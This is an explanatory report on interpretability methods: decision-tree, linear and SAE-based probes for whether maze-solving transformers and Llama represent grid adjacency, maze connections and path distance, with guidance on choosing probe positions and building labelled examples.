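# Decision-tree probes for world structure: testing whether sequence models represent graph connectivity or grid adjacency

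## Mazes as text, hidden activations and probes

A decision-tree probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's hidden activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. If the classifier can predict a known fact from those numbers, they contain the fact in some form, and the classifier's few tests show which numbers carry it. Researchers have applied the method to sequence models, networks trained to predict the next item in a sequence, using sequences that describe mazes or record board games. The main study of mazes is *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* by Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), who trained small models to solve mazes and then looked for the maze's layout inside them.

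A model that outputs correct paths may build an internal map of which cells connect and derive the route from it, or it may depend on shortcuts, such as a tendency to step towards the target, that happen to give the right answer on most of the mazes in the test. The output can be the same either way. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the extreme case of a program that could predict every board state in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, which it would be unhelpful to describe as having a model of the game. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, conclude more generally that input and output alone give too little evidence about the mechanism between them.

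Scores on maze tasks can be misleading. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) describes one model trained only on mazes without forks. On new mazes of that kind, 87.1% of its paths ended at the target, but only 54.3% avoided crossing walls. Stricter scoring catches the paths that cross walls, but it doesn't show how the model finds the valid ones. The same problem arises with large language models. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) uses mazes written in a very similar format. It found that models tended to get lost when asked for a path directly and could succeed when the prompt had them reason first, but neither result shows what their activations contain.

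### A maze as a graph and as text

A maze on a grid is a graph. Its nodes are the cells, and its edges are the open passages between neighbouring cells. "Connection" will mean an open passage of this sort in a particular maze. "Grid adjacency" is the weaker relation of lying side by side, with or without a wall in between, and it is the same in every maze. Here is a 3×3 example, smaller than the mazes in the study, with each cell numbered by row and then column:

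```
(0,0)───(0,1)   (0,2)
          │       │
(1,0)───(1,1)   (1,2)
  │       │       │
(2,0)   (2,1)───(2,2)
```

The grid has twelve pairs of grid-adjacent cells, and eight of these pairs are connections. Cells (0,1) and (0,2) are grid-adjacent, but a wall separates them, so the route from (0,0) to (0,2) must go down to the bottom row and back up the right-hand side.

The models receive this maze as text. The format comes from maze-dataset, a software library that Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023) presented in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*. Leaving out the marker tokens that open and close each part, the example becomes:

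| Part | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Connections | (2,1) ↔ (1,1) ; (0,0) ↔ (0,1) ; (1,2) ↔ (2,2) ; (1,0) ↔ (2,0) ; (0,1) ↔ (1,1) ; (2,2) ↔ (2,1) ; (0,2) ↔ (1,2) ; (1,1) ↔ (1,0) ; |
| Origin | (0,0) |
| Target | (0,2) |
| Path | (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (2,1) (2,2) (1,2) (0,2) |

The library shuffles the connections, so an entry's position in the list doesn't indicate its location in the maze. Either cell of a pair can come first. A wall is represented only by the absence of a connection from the list.

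Each cell in this format is a single token, the unit in which a model handles text, so the model cannot compare the digits in (0,1) with those of another cell. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbours are no more alike than those for opposite corners. In their earlier study, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that after training, cells a short distance apart on the grid tended to have similar token vectors. This is evidence only about grid adjacency, because a cell's token vector is the same in every maze and cannot record where a particular maze's walls are. The model has to work those out from the list each time.

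Spies and colleagues generated their mazes with a constrained randomised depth-first search. The basic algorithm starts in one cell, opens a passage to a random unvisited neighbour, continues from there, and backs up whenever it runs out of unvisited neighbours. The resulting maze has no loops, so exactly one route joins any two connected cells. At test time the model receives everything up to the marker that opens the path. It then generates the path by repeatedly taking the most probable next token, even if that means stepping through a wall, until it produces the closing marker.

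### Inside the transformer

Both models in the study are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token's position is its place in the sequence, counting from 0 at the opening marker, so the semicolon after (0,0) ↔ (0,1) in the table has position 8. The computation at that position can use only the tokens at positions 0 through 8.

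The residual stream is the vector that the transformer keeps at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every layer so far. In the example, all eight semicolons start from the same token vector. If the stream at position 8 later contains anything about (0,0) or (0,1), a layer must have added it.

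Attention heads do this moving of information between positions. Each layer has several, and they work in parallel. Leaving aside some scaling, a head adds the following vector to the stream at position *i*:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the stream at position *j*. The weights $A_{ij}$ add up to one and set how much position *i* takes from itself and each earlier position. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which are the same for every input after training, determine what the head copies and in what form it writes the copy. A head at position 8, the semicolon, could put most of its weight on positions 7 and 5, which hold (0,1) and (0,0). The stream at the semicolon would then contain a blend of the two cells, which together identify a connection. Spies and colleagues found first-layer heads with this pattern in both of their models. After the heads, each layer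 applies a small network, the MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

### Stan and Terry

Spies and colleagues trained many transformers with different settings and kept the best one for each of two ways of encoding position. They named these models Stan and Terry.

| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | learned | rotary |
| Layers | 6 | 6 |
| Width of the residual stream | 512 | 512 |
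| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Parameters | 19,225,660 | 18,963,516 |
| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |

A transformer needs some encoding of position because attention ignores token order, apart from the causal mask that blocks it from looking ahead. Stan adds a learned position vector to each token's vector at the start, so the residual stream mixes the token's identity with its position. Terry uses rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that a head compares when it sets its attention weights. The angle depends on position, so the comparison depends on the distance between the two tokens, and nothing is added to the residual stream. The two models' parameter counts differ by 262,144, exactly the size of Stan's table of 512 position vectors with 512 entries each.

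The training mazes were either 5×5 and fully connected, or 6×6 and sparsely connected, meaning that passages reach only some of the cells. Spies and colleagues placed both kinds inside a 7×7 grid so that all 49 cell tokens appeared in training and a full 7×7 maze would contain no new ones. The text of a full 7×7 maze would still be much longer, because a loop-free maze that reaches every cell has 48 connections at 7×7, compared with 24 at 5×5. Only rotary models in the sweep had any success with lists longer than those in training, and Stan's failure on long lists complicates some of the later experiments.

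Stan and Terry also differ in their number of attention heads. Position encoding is a plausible cause of the differences between their internal representations, but a comparison of only one model of each kind cannot isolate its effect.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and decision trees

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a known fact from a model's activations. In the 3×3 example, the fact might be whether a passage joins (0,0) and (0,1). The researchers generate the mazes themselves, so they can label as many activation vectors as they need. The most common kind of probe, the linear probe, multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes on the vector at the marker that opens the path, one probe for each cell and direction, and could reconstruct the walls of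 the maze from that single position.

A linear probe has a drawback when the aim is to find out how a model encodes something. It spreads its weights over all 512 entries, and it searches for whatever fact the researcher chose in advance, whether or not the model's own computation divides things up that way. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the other end. It is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

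$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction in the residual stream, *b* is a constant vector, and $f_i$ is how strongly direction *i* is active on this input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of *x* and penalises activity, so nearly all the strengths are zero on any given input. A feature is a strength $f_i$ together with its direction $d_i$.

The list is longer than the vector because of the hypothesis, called superposition, that networks may store more separate items than they have dimensions by letting the directions for different items overlap. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, for instance, reports decomposing a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applies the same idea to several kinds of activation in language models, including the residual stream.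 Spies and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream just after the first layer, using 2,048 features, four times the stream's width. On average, about 21 of these were active at once in Terry and about 28 in Stan. At the semicolon after (0,0) ↔ (0,1), the SAE therefore replaces 512 numbers that are hard to interpret individually with a couple of dozen active features, one of which may represent the connection.

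A decision tree classifies an input through a series of threshold tests, each on one entry of the input. With the SAE's features as input, a tree for the connection between (0,0) and (0,1) might have just one test: if feature 40 is above 0.5, the answer is "present", otherwise "absent" (the numbers are invented). A tree with only one test is called a stump. Training selects the feature and threshold that best separate the labelled examples, so the fitted tree, unlike a linear probe with hundreds of non-zero weights, shows which features it depends on.

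### What counts as a world model

Spies and colleagues present their findings as evidence of world models, which they define, following Millière and Buckner, as "structure preserving [...] causally efficacious representations" of an environment. To preserve the structure of the 3×3 maze, a representation would have to mark (0,0) and (0,1) as joined, (0,1) and (0,2) as separated, and each of the other ten adjacent pairs correctly. A representation of grid adjacency alone would fail, since it would treat all twelve pairs alike. The representation would also have to be causally efficacious, meaning that it affects the model's output. If someone changed the activations so that they represented a passage between (0,1) and (0,2), the model should output the short path along the top row, even though the text it received lists no such passage.

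High probe accuracy shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but later layers may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could recover the word from the ripples, yet nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. They also cite a stricter standard from the philosophy of representation, under which an activation pattern represents a fact only if it carries information about that fact, affects behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent the fact. Ordinary probing tests only the first requirement. Testing the others requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activations while the model runs.

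Li and colleagues put the first half of the definition in mathematical form. Let *w* be a maze, α the function that writes it out as text, $f_1$ the part of the model up to the chosen layer, *g* the probe, and φ(*w*) the true set of connections. The activations contain a world model if

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

holds to a good approximation, with both *g* and φ restricted to simple functions. Without that restriction the definition would be empty, because a sufficiently complicated *g* could do all the work itself. It is enough that the activations represent the current state of the environment; Li and colleagues do not require the model to simulate the effects of actions.

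One proposed condition for calling a world model "learned" is that no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same answer as the probe. This is hard to show for mazes written as text, because the prompt lists every connection and a probe might do little more than recover that list. However, no single token in the prompt stands for a connection. The pairing of (0,0) with (0,1) is spread over separate tokens whose positions change whenever the list is shuffled, so a model that represents the pair in one vector has at least combined information from those tokens.

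The decision trees indicate that both models gather information about each connection. Terry encoded each connection in a single feature at the semicolon, while Stan used two features, one specific to that connection and one common to all of them.

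## Choosing which fact to test and where in the sequence to look

The fact a probe predicts and the token position where it reads the activations largely determine what a high score can mean. For example, a probe that reads a connection right after the text lists it may be detecting a copy of two nearby tokens, while a probe at the end of the prompt can succeed only if the model has carried the information there.

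### Grid adjacency, connections and path distance

In the 3×3 example, cells (0,1) and (0,2) are grid-adjacent, but no passage joins them, and the route from one to the other is five steps long. A probe could target any of these facts, and a model could represent one of them without the others.

Grid adjacency is the same in every maze, so a model can store it in its weights, the numbers that training fixes. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, distinguish two ways of storing a fixed graph. If Φ(*u*) is the token vector of node *u*, the model's score for *v* as a neighbour of *u* can take either of these forms:

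$$\Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Phi(u)^\top \Phi(v)$$

With the matrix *W*, the token vectors can be arbitrary, because *W* is a lookup table of edges. Without *W*, the vectors themselves have to reflect the graph, and their dot products also indicate roughly how far apart two nodes are, even if the two never appeared together in training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that transformers trained to memorise a graph tended towards this geometric arrangement, though the researchers could only partly explain why.

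Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that maze models have similar token vectors for cells a short distance apart, which is a sign that the models represent grid adjacency. Shuffling the connection list doesn't hide grid adjacency from the model, since every entry still pairs two neighbours. A lack of similarity would have shown little, because a model with unrelated token vectors could still store adjacency in a lookup table in a later layer.

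Connections differ between mazes, so fixed weights cannot hold them, and a probe has to find them in the activations. A probe meant to test for connections can easily measure adjacency instead. The 3×3 grid has 36 pairs of cells, of which 12 are grid-adjacent and 8 are connected. A probe that ignored the walls and answered "connected" for every adjacent pair and no others would be right on 32 of the 36 pairs, or 89%. On the adjacent pairs alone, it would be right on 8 of 12. Testing one fixed pair across many mazes, as Spies and colleagues did with their decision trees, avoids this problem because the pair's adjacency never varies and so cannot help the probe.

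Even when the graph is fixed, its edges need a separate test from its nodes. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studies a transformer trained on random walks of a taxi through Manhattan, where the streets are the same in every sequence. The researchers could decode the taxi's current intersection very accurately, but they needed another test to show that the model had stored which intersections each street joins. They added the direction for one intersection to the residual stream, fed the model a move, and ranked the intersections by how much their directions grew afterwards. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6% of the streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%. Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the model's illegal moves to errors in locating the taxi on a largely accurate map, whereas earlier researchers had taken those moves as a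 sign that the map was incoherent.

Path distance is harder for a model than a connection because no single entry in the list gives it. The model has to combine entries, which takes layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) gives a bound for a class of transformers that receive the whole table of edges as input. If no layer wrongly links separate parts of the graph, a model with *L* layers can detect a route only between nodes at most $3^L$ steps apart. The limit is three steps for one layer and nine for two, so the six-step route from (0,0) to (0,2) would need at least two layers. Stan and Terry first have to assemble the edges from text, so the exact numbers don't carry over to them. Still, a distance probe that failed after the first layer would be weak evidence about the rest of the network.

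Reachability, or whether any route exists, is a poor target for many of these mazes. In a fully connected 5×5 maze a route always exists, so a probe could score 100% without using the activations. Reachability is a meaningful test only in the sparse mazes.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, show how far apart the listed and the derived facts can appear. Their six-layer model finds paths through trees of 16 nodes, which it receives as a list of edges. Linear probes could read individual edges after the first layer. The children of the node that the path had currently reached were a different matter: a probe at that position scored 0 after layer four, 0.48 after layer five and 0.98 after layer six. (These are F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false detections and reach 1 when there are neither.)

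### Copied tokens at the semicolon

The same model also clearly illustrates local copying. Each edge in its input is a source token followed by a target token. A probe at the target's position identified the edge with an F1 of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute the jump to the layer's single attention head, which copies the source token's information one position forward. At the source's position, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because the causal mask hides the target from it. The perfect score is therefore evidence of one copying step, which a model could perform without representing the tree as a whole.

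In the maze format, the semicolon after each connection is the first position that can attend to both cells without being a cell token itself. Spies and colleagues also chose it because three of Stan's eight first-layer heads, and all four of Terry's, attend from each semicolon to the connection's two cells, one and three positions back.

Stan's three heads divide their attention between neighbouring cells largely by parity. A cell has even parity if its row and column numbers add up to an even number and odd parity otherwise, so two neighbouring cells always have opposite parity. Head 3 mostly attends to the even cell of the pair and head 7 to the odd cell. Head 5 more often splits its attention between the two positions and sometimes fills in for head 7. Together, the heads collect both cells whichever one the list names first. Spies and colleagues traced the preference by parity to the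 match between the semicolon's token vector and those of the cells, and the focus on one and three tokens back to the position vectors. Terry's pattern is less tidy, with heads that seem to specialise by parity only in certain regions of the grid.

After position 100, Stan's heads shift their attention to the tokens five and seven positions back. Semicolons occupy every fourth position, so for a semicolon those tokens are the two cells of the entry before the one just listed. These heads would then give a semicolon late in a long list information about the wrong connection, which would mislead a probe trained to predict the entry just listed. The last semicolon in a full 5×5 maze is at position 96, just before the shift. The shift may be related to Stan's failure on lists longer than those in its training data, though the attention patterns alone don't establish that.

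Attention shows where a head reads from, so Spies and colleagues also checked what the heads write. For each connection they calculated

$$v = \sum_{h}\sum_{c} a_{h,c}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, t_c$$

where $t_c$ is the token vector of cell *c*, $a_{h,c}$ is the average attention that head *h* pays to it from the semicolon, and $W_{OV}^h$ is the head's combined copying matrix (the product $W_O W_V$). The sum runs over Stan's three heads and the two cells of the pair. They compared *v* with the direction that the SAE had learned for the same connection and found excellent agreement, once they had subtracted a share of the feature common to all connections. They set the size of that share to maximise the match, which flatters the result somewhat, but replacing the heads' outputs also changed the expected features.

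On this evidence, Stan's connection feature is mostly a blend of two copied cells. When a decision tree reads it from the semicolon's vector after the first layer, the result shows that the model has combined the two cells in one vector that identifies the pair. That is less than a map of the maze, since the semicolon after the second entry can draw on at most two connections and walls have no semicolons of their own. Any map at this stage is spread over the whole list, with one vector for each open passage. That could be a good way to store a maze if later layers read those vectors when they choose the path.

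Separator tokens can hold more than their own entry, especially in deeper layers. In Brinkmann and colleagues' model, tokens with no useful content of their own, such as commas, stored path segments several edges long. After layer four, a linear probe recovered these segments with an F1 of 0.93. A connection found at a semicolon in a late layer would therefore be harder to explain as a plain copy, so researchers need to report the layer along with the position.

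In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) report what looks like a wider map after only one layer. They trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes. The input lists the edges, each followed by a marker token much like the semicolon. The distances between the vectors at these markers closely matched the distances between edges in a standard mathematical embedding of the line graph, with a correlation of 0.92 in the four-head model. In the line graph, every edge of the original graph becomes a node, and two nodes are joined if their edges meet.

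Some of that match could come from copying. Suppose that the vector at each marker is simply the sum of the edge's two node vectors, and that the node vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. For an edge joining *a* and *b* and another joining *c* and *d*,

$$(t_a + t_b)\cdot(t_c + t_d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the edges share a node} \\ 0 & \text{if they do not} \end{cases}$$

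These values are exactly the connections of the line graph. A set of vectors that each blend two tokens would therefore contain the line graph's structure, even if each vector described only its own edge. Because the mask prevents a marker from using later edges, Cohen and colleagues also averaged the distances over 100 versions of each graph, with the nodes relabelled and the edges reshuffled. The averaged result can look more complete than the vectors in any one run.

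### The whole maze at the path marker

Ivanitskiy and colleagues placed their probes at the marker that opens the path, which is the last token of the prompt. This marker can attend to the entire list, and its own token vector is the same in every maze, so any information about the maze's walls that a probe reads there must have come from other positions.

They concentrated on two transformers. The smaller, hallway, has about 1.2 million parameters, and they trained it only on mazes without forks. The larger, jirpy, has about 9.6 million, and they trained it on mazes with several forks. Their table of settings swaps these sizes. A transformer with *L* layers of width *d* usually has around $12Ld^2$ parameters, which gives 1.2 million for hallway (6 layers, width 128) and 9.4 million for jirpy (12 layers, width 256), in agreement with the paper's text. On 6×6 mazes made by depth-first search,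 jirpy produced exactly the right path 82.4% of the time and hallway 24.2%.

They trained a separate set of linear probes for every layer, with four probes per cell. The rule for the probe at cell (*x*, *y*) and direction *dir* in layer *l* was

$$R_l \cdot p_l(x, y, dir) > 0.5 \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \text{there is a wall on that side}$$

where $R_l$ is the residual stream at the path marker and $p_l$ is the learned direction. The 3×3 example would need 36 such probes per layer. Of these, 24 cover the twelve grid-adjacent pairs, each from both sides. The other 12 cover the outer walls, which are always present and so raise the average accuracy. Apart from the outer boundary, these probes test the same fact as the decision trees do, but all of them read one vector.

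Averaged over 15,000 mazes, the accuracy of the probes on jirpy peaked at layer 2, where their reconstructions contained few mistakes, and fell in later layers. This early peak fits a two-step process in which the first layer joins the cells of each connection at its semicolon and the next layer collects the results. Ivanitskiy and colleagues did not trace these steps in this model.

They also probed many other models from their training sweeps. In five strong models, the best probes exceeded 90% accuracy, and the best layer was layer 2 in four of them and layer 3 in the fifth. In models that solved mazes poorly, any map often developed in later layers, and probe accuracy never exceeded 80%. Some models performed well even though the probes found no clear linear map, but the very best models all had one.

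Hallway did not develop a clear linear map either, but one of its last-layer heads did track open passages. During path generation, this head attended overwhelmingly to cells one step away along an open passage. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call it an adjacency head, which is slightly misleading because it mostly tracks connections, and a pure grid-adjacency head would attend equally to neighbours behind walls. A little of its attention did go to cells at longer, odd path distances. They explain this by noting that a grid neighbour behind a wall is always an odd number of steps away. They found the head by measuring how much each head's output raised the probability of the correct next token, but they did not disable it to see whether the model needed it. Still, the attention pattern suggests that a model could look up the exits from its current cell one step at a time, without first collecting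 the maze into one vector. A probe could then fail at the path marker even if the model had a working representation elsewhere.

There is separate evidence that jirpy's early layers distinguish neighbours connected by a passage from those separated by a wall. The researchers used the tuned lens, which fits a linear translation from each layer's activations to those of the last layer, to read next-token probabilities from each layer. Across 50 generated paths, connected neighbours gained probability relative to walled-off ones after layer 2, where the wall probes also performed best.

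Ivanitskiy and colleagues then trained new probes on copies of the models saved at different points in training. Jirpy's probe accuracy improved most when its maze-solving improved most sharply. *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2024), the published version, presents this match in timing prominently. We would expect such a match if the map helped the model solve mazes, but many things inside a network change when its performance jumps. In the 2023 paper, Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the evidence as suggestive but incomplete. Attempts to change the model's behaviour by intervening along the probes' directions failed.

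A probe at the path marker therefore supports a stronger claim than one at a semicolon, but still a limited one. Each connection has its own direction at the semicolons. A single head that attended evenly to all the semicolons would add those directions together at the path marker, and linear probes could then read off every wall. The vector would contain the same connections as the list, but no information about routes. To show that the model had computed a route by this point, a probe would have to predict something that is not in the list, such as the distance from the origin to the target.

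### A random walk through a grid of words

Large language models can also receive a grid without a list of its connections. In *ICLR* (short for in-context learning of representations), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", to the cells of a 4×4 grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk through the grid, written as a sequence of words. The grid has no walls, so two cells are connected exactly when they are adjacent. But the arrangement is new in each prompt, so the model has to work out the neighbours from the text, as Stan and Terry do with passages.

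For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the activations from its appearances among the most recent 50 tokens. They projected the 16 averages onto the two directions in which they varied most, known as principal components. With enough context, the averages after layer 26 lay in a recognisable, slightly distorted grid. To put a number on this they used the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

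where $h_i$ is the average vector for word *i*, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before the model began to put much more probability on valid next words. Their interpretation was that the model first reorganises its representations to match the grid and that this lets it predict the next step.

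They did consider whether the model might just be repeating neighbours it had already seen. On a graph with *n* nodes, a model that answered correctly whenever the current word had appeared before would have an expected accuracy of

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

after *l* words, treating the words as independent draws. For a 25-cell grid that is already 98% after 100 words. Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then quickly, and it did not follow this curve or a variant that required two earlier appearances. This rules out a copier with perfect recall. A copier that needed more repetitions, or that recalled unreliably, could still start slowly.

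*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a reply to the study, argues that copying can explain the results. An induction circuit combines two types of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information from each token to the next, and induction heads use it to find what followed the current word earlier. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" at the next "apple". Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so every such prediction is valid.

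The reply tested the idea on the same model and 4×4 grid by zeroing the outputs of selected heads. The model has 1,024 heads.

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid next words |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

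Choosing among the 16 words at random would give an accuracy of about 0.2. The grid pattern remained after the loss of the 32 induction heads, even though accuracy was then low, but it broke down without the previous-token heads.

Local copying can produce such a pattern by itself. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* demonstrates this with 16 random vectors, to each of which it adds the average of its neighbours' vectors:

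$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

Here *N*(*i*) is the set of neighbours of word *i*. The original vectors show no structure, but after this one step their first two principal components form a clear grid. In Llama, a previous-token head mixes each occurrence of a word with only one neighbour, the word just before it. The average over many occurrences therefore contains a share of every neighbour. The individual activations fit this account, since the vector for "math" after "plane", for example, tended to lie between the averages for those two words.

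So part of the map comes from the researchers' averaging. An individual vector may contain the current word and the previous one, much as the vector at a semicolon contains two cells. This objection does not apply to Ivanitskiy and colleagues' probes at the path marker, because they reconstruct the maze from one vector in one run.

Copying is probably only part of the explanation. The toy calculation adds neighbours' vectors unchanged, but real heads transform what they copy. Previous-token heads are also active from the start of the sequence, while the grid emerges only after many words. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a theory of this gradual emergence in which the representations converge both as the context grows and from layer to layer.

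Park and colleagues also ran a preliminary intervention, changing the first two principal components of the last word's activation to match the average for another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Those components evidently affect the output, but an induction circuit might respond in the same way. The edit makes the current word resemble the other word, and the circuit would then retrieve whatever had followed the other word.

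Even if the activations encode the grid, the model might make only limited use of it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, repeated the random-walk task with four open-weight models and then added a few examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two cells below it. Accuracy on new words was highest on the smallest grids, at around 40%. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75% on those grids, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The activations also encoded the grid structure more weakly for the rule examples than for the walk.

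Fact, position and layer together limit the claim that a successful probe can support:

| Fact | Position | Layer | Claim that a success would license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid adjacency | The cells' own tokens | Before the first layer | Training has taught the model which cells are neighbours in every maze. Walls play no part. |
| Connection | Semicolon after that connection | After the first layer | The model has brought the two cells together in one vector, possibly by copying alone. |
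| Connection, for every pair | Path marker | Layer 2 or 3 in the best models | The model has gathered the whole list into one vector. |
| Path distance | Path marker | Probably later than the connections | The model has combined connections into a fact that the text does not state. |
| Neighbouring words in a random walk | Average over many occurrences of each word | Late layers (26 of 32 in Llama) | The averages reflect the grid. A single vector may contain only a word and its predecessor. |

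## Preparing the labelled examples

Once researchers have chosen a connection and a position, they need activation vectors with the label "present" or "absent". For a decision tree that reads SAE features at the semicolons, the steps are:

1. Generate mazes that the transformer did not see in training, and write them out as text.
2. Run the transformer on each prompt and store the residual stream at every semicolon after the chosen layer.
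3. Pass each stored vector through the SAE to get its 2,048 feature strengths.
4. Attach the label, the number of the maze and the connection that the text has just listed.
5. Split the mazes into a training set and a test set, then balance the labels within each set.

The labels come directly from the generator. The *maze-dataset* library (Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues, 2025) stores a maze as two grids of true-or-false values, one for passages leading down and one for passages leading right. Each passage therefore appears only once, under its upper or left-hand cell. The passage between (0,1) and (1,1) is stored under (0,1), so a script that looked under (1,1) would get the value for a different pair of cells.

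Spies and colleagues used 10,000 examples per connection, half with the connection present and half with it absent. In the caption, they attribute these examples to the SAEs, but an SAE trains without labels, so the number almost certainly refers to the trees. The same mazes can supply examples for every tree, because each semicolon gives a positive example for one connection and a possible negative for all the others. In fully connected 6×6 mazes, a given connection is present in about 58% of mazes on average, so 5,000 positives require roughly 8,600 mazes.

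### Splitting by maze

If the label is whether a passage joins (0,0) and (0,1) anywhere in the maze, and a researcher stores an activation vector at every step of the path, all the vectors from one maze have the same label. A random split of the vectors would put some from almost every maze in both the training and test sets. A flexible probe could then learn to recognise individual mazes, perhaps by their origin and target, and score well on the test set even if the activations contained no information about the passage.

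Splitting by maze prevents this, as long as copies of a maze with a reshuffled list or new endpoints stay on the same side of the split. The risk is smaller for the vector at a semicolon after the first layer, which mostly contains information about that semicolon's own two cells, but splitting by maze has no drawback there. Researchers who probe other systems similarly split by whole episodes. For example, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses 80% of episodes for training and 20% for testing.

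*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports maze probes trained and tested on separate mazes. Probes for facts about a whole maze had 800 training mazes and 200 test mazes, and probes for facts about single cells had 102,400 training cells and 25,600 test cells. Cells from the same maze are not independent, so the cell counts overstate the amount of independent data. The study repeated each fit with five random seeds and found that several probes reached accuracies of 77.8% to 84.9% without settling on a stable direction across seeds.

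If a dataset contains duplicate mazes, splitting it by maze number can put the same maze in both the training and test sets. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that exact duplicates were rare even in large datasets, and their library can filter out both exact and near duplicates. Duplicates are more common on very small grids. Only 192 loop-free mazes reach every cell of a 3×3 grid, so a set of 10,000 would contain each one about 52 times on average. A 5×5 grid allows 557,568,000 such mazes.

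### Examples of an absent connection

A positive example is the vector at the semicolon right after the connection. Spies and colleagues say their trees read the semicolon immediately after the connection's definition, but this can be true of only half their examples, because an absent connection has no semicolon of its own. They do not state where the other 5,000 examples came from, or how they separated training from test data. They promised in the March 2025 version of the paper to release the code on publication.

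The missing detail matters because a probe can use any difference between the two groups of vectors to separate them, even one unrelated to the connection.

The most natural negative examples are the semicolons after other connections. All the examples then have the same token, so a probe can't separate them by detecting semicolons. But this changes the label's meaning from "the maze contains this connection" to "this connection was just listed". Spies and colleagues note that a connection's feature is almost always exactly zero at the semicolons of other connections, so a tree trained on that feature would predict "absent" there even if the maze contained the connection.

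These negatives also allow a shortcut. In a 6×6 grid, the pair (2,2) and (2,3) is one of 60 grid-adjacent pairs. Of the other 59, only three include (2,2). If the negatives come equally from all 59, a probe that detects only the cell (2,2) is right on every positive and on 56 of every 59 negatives, so it scores 97% on balanced data. To prevent this, researchers can take the negatives from the six pairs that share one cell with the target. The same probe then scores 75%, while the score of a probe that detects the pair itself is unaffected. Positives and negatives should also come from the same range of list positions, since Stan's residual stream contains the position as well as the token.

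Negatives from other kinds of token, such as cells or arrows, are much worse, because a probe could then score 100% by detecting semicolons. There is some reason to suspect that Stan's negatives included such tokens, because its trees used a general semicolon feature, number 1422, along with a feature specific to the connection. If every negative came from a semicolon, a feature equally active at all semicolons could not help a tree. So either the strength of feature 1422 varies between connections in a way that helps the tree, or some negatives came from other tokens. In the second case, the sampling may have contributed to Stan's two-feature result. It probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the models, because Terry's trees needed only one feature, presumably with the same kind of negatives.

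Another option is to build matched mazes that differ as little as possible. In a loop-free maze that reaches every cell, closing one passage cuts the maze in two, so another must open to rejoin the parts. In the 3×3 example from the start of the report, closing the passage between (1,0) and (2,0) isolates the bottom-left corner, and opening one between (2,0) and (2,1) reconnects it. If the new entry takes the old one's place in the list, the semicolons after the two entries have the same position and the same preceding text, apart from the entries themselves.

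Spies and colleagues first tried a related method, comparing the features active in mazes with and without certain connections. It worked for only some connections, partly because the features representing the path also changed. Matched mazes can avoid that problem if the origin and target lie on the same side of the closed passage, because the route between them is then the same in both mazes. In the example, the route from (0,0) to (0,2) never enters the bottom-left corner, so the swap does not change it.

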